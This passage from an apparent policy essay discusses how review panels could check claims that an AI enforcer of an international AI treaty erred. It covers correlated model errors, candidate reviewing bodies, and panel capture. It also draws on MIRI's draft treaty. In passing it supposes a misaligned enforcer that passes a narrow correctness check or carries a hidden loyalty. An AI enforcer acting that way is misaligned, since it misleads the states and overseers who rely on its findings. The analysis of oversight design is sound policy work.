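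The evidence closest to a treaty dispute comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

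These are honest mistakes rather than capture. Still, if a state found that a document misled one model, it could reasonably expect the document to mislead others. The reviewers' model might also share the enforcer's mistakes. If both misread the treaty, A would lose a good claim. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right if it had made the same mistake.

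Reviewers should count agreement among AI models as one or two opinions at most. They would do better to use the models to find records that a person can check. Each reviewer should also write down a view of the central question before seeing any model's conclusion, because a panel whose members all start from the same AI summary has lost some of its independence.

### Candidates in late 2026

No existing organisation could do the whole job. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have technical staff and experience in testing advanced models. But the British institute is part of the science ministry, and the American centre is part of the Commerce Department. If A were China, it would have no reason to accept their verdict, just as the United States would have no reason to accept a Chinese institute's. Such institutes would be more useful as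 laboratories, with two from rival states running the same test.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more broadly representative. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Its job is to summarise existing research in an annual report that doesn't prescribe policy. It has no laboratory and no power to demand logs or inspect a data centre. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. The panel could perhaps help decide what qualifications reviewers need, but it was not designed to settle accusations against a government.

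Independent evaluators came closest to doing this kind of review when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, but they depended on OpenAI for access. METR is also a small organisation based in California, and Beijing might see it as American regardless of its staff's views of the US government. A treaty could give such evaluators a legal right to the records, but it would not resolve concerns about their nationality.

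A standing body on the OPCW model would have permanent staff, designated laboratories, inspection rights and a budget shared among its members. It would take years to build, so the parties to an AI treaty would have to start well before the enforcer made its first finding. Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it did not enter into force until April 1997. The parties should also keep the body separate from the inspectors and the enforcer's operator. The OPCW lacked that separation in the Douma dispute, when it had to answer complaints about its own investigation.

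The most practical choice is probably a small permanent office that keeps the roster, the money and copies of the records, and draws a new panel by lot for each claim. The panel could send technical work to government institutes and independent evaluators. Because each panel would be new, a party that wanted to control a verdict would have little time to find out whom to approach. The office would be the obvious target because it would run the draw, so several parties should hold copies of the roster and be able to check every draw.

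### A council of governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would leave such decisions to governments. MIRI's draft treaty exists in two versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This version does not include an AI enforcer, and it says that it is an illustration and that its writers are not well versed in international law.

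Under Article XI, a state that suspects a breach notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can take it to an Executive Council of 15 governments. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten serve two-year terms. The Council can ask technical staff to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

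Article XII allows a state to take actions ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, as a last resort, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence in violation of the treaty. As soon as security permits, the state must publish a statement of its targets and the conditions for stopping. The Council reviews every such action afterwards and can punish a state whose action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. Any party can also complain under Article XI that another has misused these powers.

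If the parties added an enforcer to this treaty, State B could treat the enforcer's finding as credible evidence and destroy State A's data centre before anyone had checked for a defect. The Council could punish State B later but could not undo the strike. An enforcer's finding alone should therefore not be enough to justify force, except perhaps where waiting for inspectors would be more dangerous.

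Human control does not make the Council neutral, because its members are governments with allies and rivals. Calculations that assume randomly chosen panel members therefore do not apply to it. No member has a veto, and a similar rule would have helped in the Syrian case, but Article XI does not stop a member from voting on its own alleged breach. Ten members must be present for a decision, so any six could prevent one by staying away.

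*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a Council that starts with only the United States and China and could later admit others. Scher and his co-authors say that this reflects geopolitical realities and makes the agreement easier to change. But if one country accused the other of a breach while they were the only members, the two would be the only judges, and a majority would require both votes. An outside panel could at least tell them whether the evidence was sound.

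### Whether the reviewers should be able to lift sanctions

The treaty could limit a panel to one question, such as "Did the enforcer have a defect that could have changed this finding?" The panel would publish its answer and reasons, and governments would decide what to do about the sanctions. Alternatively, the treaty could let the panel lift the sanctions itself.

A panel that can only report whether there was a defect is a less valuable target than one that can also lift sanctions. Suppose that escaping the sanctions is worth 100 to A, and that governments would lift them 30% of the time when a panel reported a defect. A corrupt report would then be worth an average of 30 to A, compared with 100 if the panel could lift the sanctions itself. A technical answer is also easier to check than a judgment about whether lifting the sanctions is wise. If the panel wrote that a replay had produced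 a different finding, another laboratory could repeat the replay and expose a lie.

The disadvantage is that governments could ignore a correct answer. If B and its allies controlled the council that received the report, A might stay under sanctions after proving its case. A default rule would reduce this risk. If the panel found a material defect, a reversible sanction would pause after 14 days unless two-thirds of the treaty parties voted to keep it. The World Trade Organization has a stronger default rule, under which members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it. The prospect of a pause would give A more reason to corrupt the panel, so a second laboratory should first confirm the technical result.

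The parties should write the review panel's question into the treaty, because whoever drafts that question during a dispute can decide the outcome. If the operator asked only whether the software had run correctly, a misaligned enforcer would pass. The panel should also be free to report a problem other than the one the complaining party alleged.

Published reasons should include any dissent, but probably not how each member voted. Vukas felt bound by his government's decision, and a reviewer from a country that punishes disloyalty could face much worse. The treaty could exclude citizens of A and of the state that stood to gain, and keep the other members' votes secret. Secret votes would make it harder to spot a member who always favoured one side, so the permanent office should keep them under seal for a later audit.

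### Who reviews the reviewers

A state could accuse the review panel of being captured, and then say the same about whoever examined that accusation. Each new level of review takes time and creates another group that someone could corrupt. If the last panel can overrule the others, an interested party only needs to control that one.

Adding levels of review may also protect less than it seems to. Suppose there are three separate five-member panels, each with a 5.8% chance of a captured majority, and a verdict needs the agreement of any two. The chance that at least two panels are captured is about 1%. If the same 15 people sat on a single panel, the chance of a captured majority would be only 0.4%. A second panel is more useful if it has different tools or records, or a narrower question to answer.

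The treaty could allow one challenge to a panel, on grounds such as a hidden payment or private contact with a party. New people should decide the challenge, as they do when an ICSID committee considers annulling an award, so that reviewers never have to judge whether their own colleague misled them. If the challenge succeeded, a completely new panel would hear the claim. A would have to raise any objection to the members soon after learning their names, so that it couldn't wait to see whether it had won before objecting.

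A could still reject the result, but others could judge the dispute from the published evidence. If inspectors had found the forbidden model in A's building, or three rival laboratories had found the same double counting in the enforcer's log, the honesty of any particular panel would matter much less. Whether the enforcer had a hidden loyalty would be harder to settle this way, because outsiders could not repeat the audit without access to the enforcer.

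### States that ignore the verdict

Powerful states often refuse to obey international courts. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Croatia, a much less powerful state, has also refused to implement the award on its border.

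A ruling can still be useful when a state refuses to take part in the case. In 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, and boycotted the resulting arbitration. The tribunal ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million, and in 2019 Russia paid €2.7 million in a settlement with the Netherlands. That was a small sum for Russia, so the case is not evidence that it would have given up an important military programme.

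The verdict on a malfunction claim would matter most to other governments. If A imports its chips, the supplier states must decide whether to keep enforcing the sanctions, and they may be unable to examine the enforcer themselves. A credible panel could persuade them to continue despite A's protests, or to stop if the enforcer's finding was defective. The panel could therefore affect A without A's consent, but only if A needs something from those states and they are willing to risk angering it.

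The same applies when the powerful state, B, is the accuser. If a panel found that a bug had produced the case against A, B might keep its own sanctions in place, but it would find it harder to make other states join in. A small state with a good claim would benefit from that even if B never admitted the mistake.
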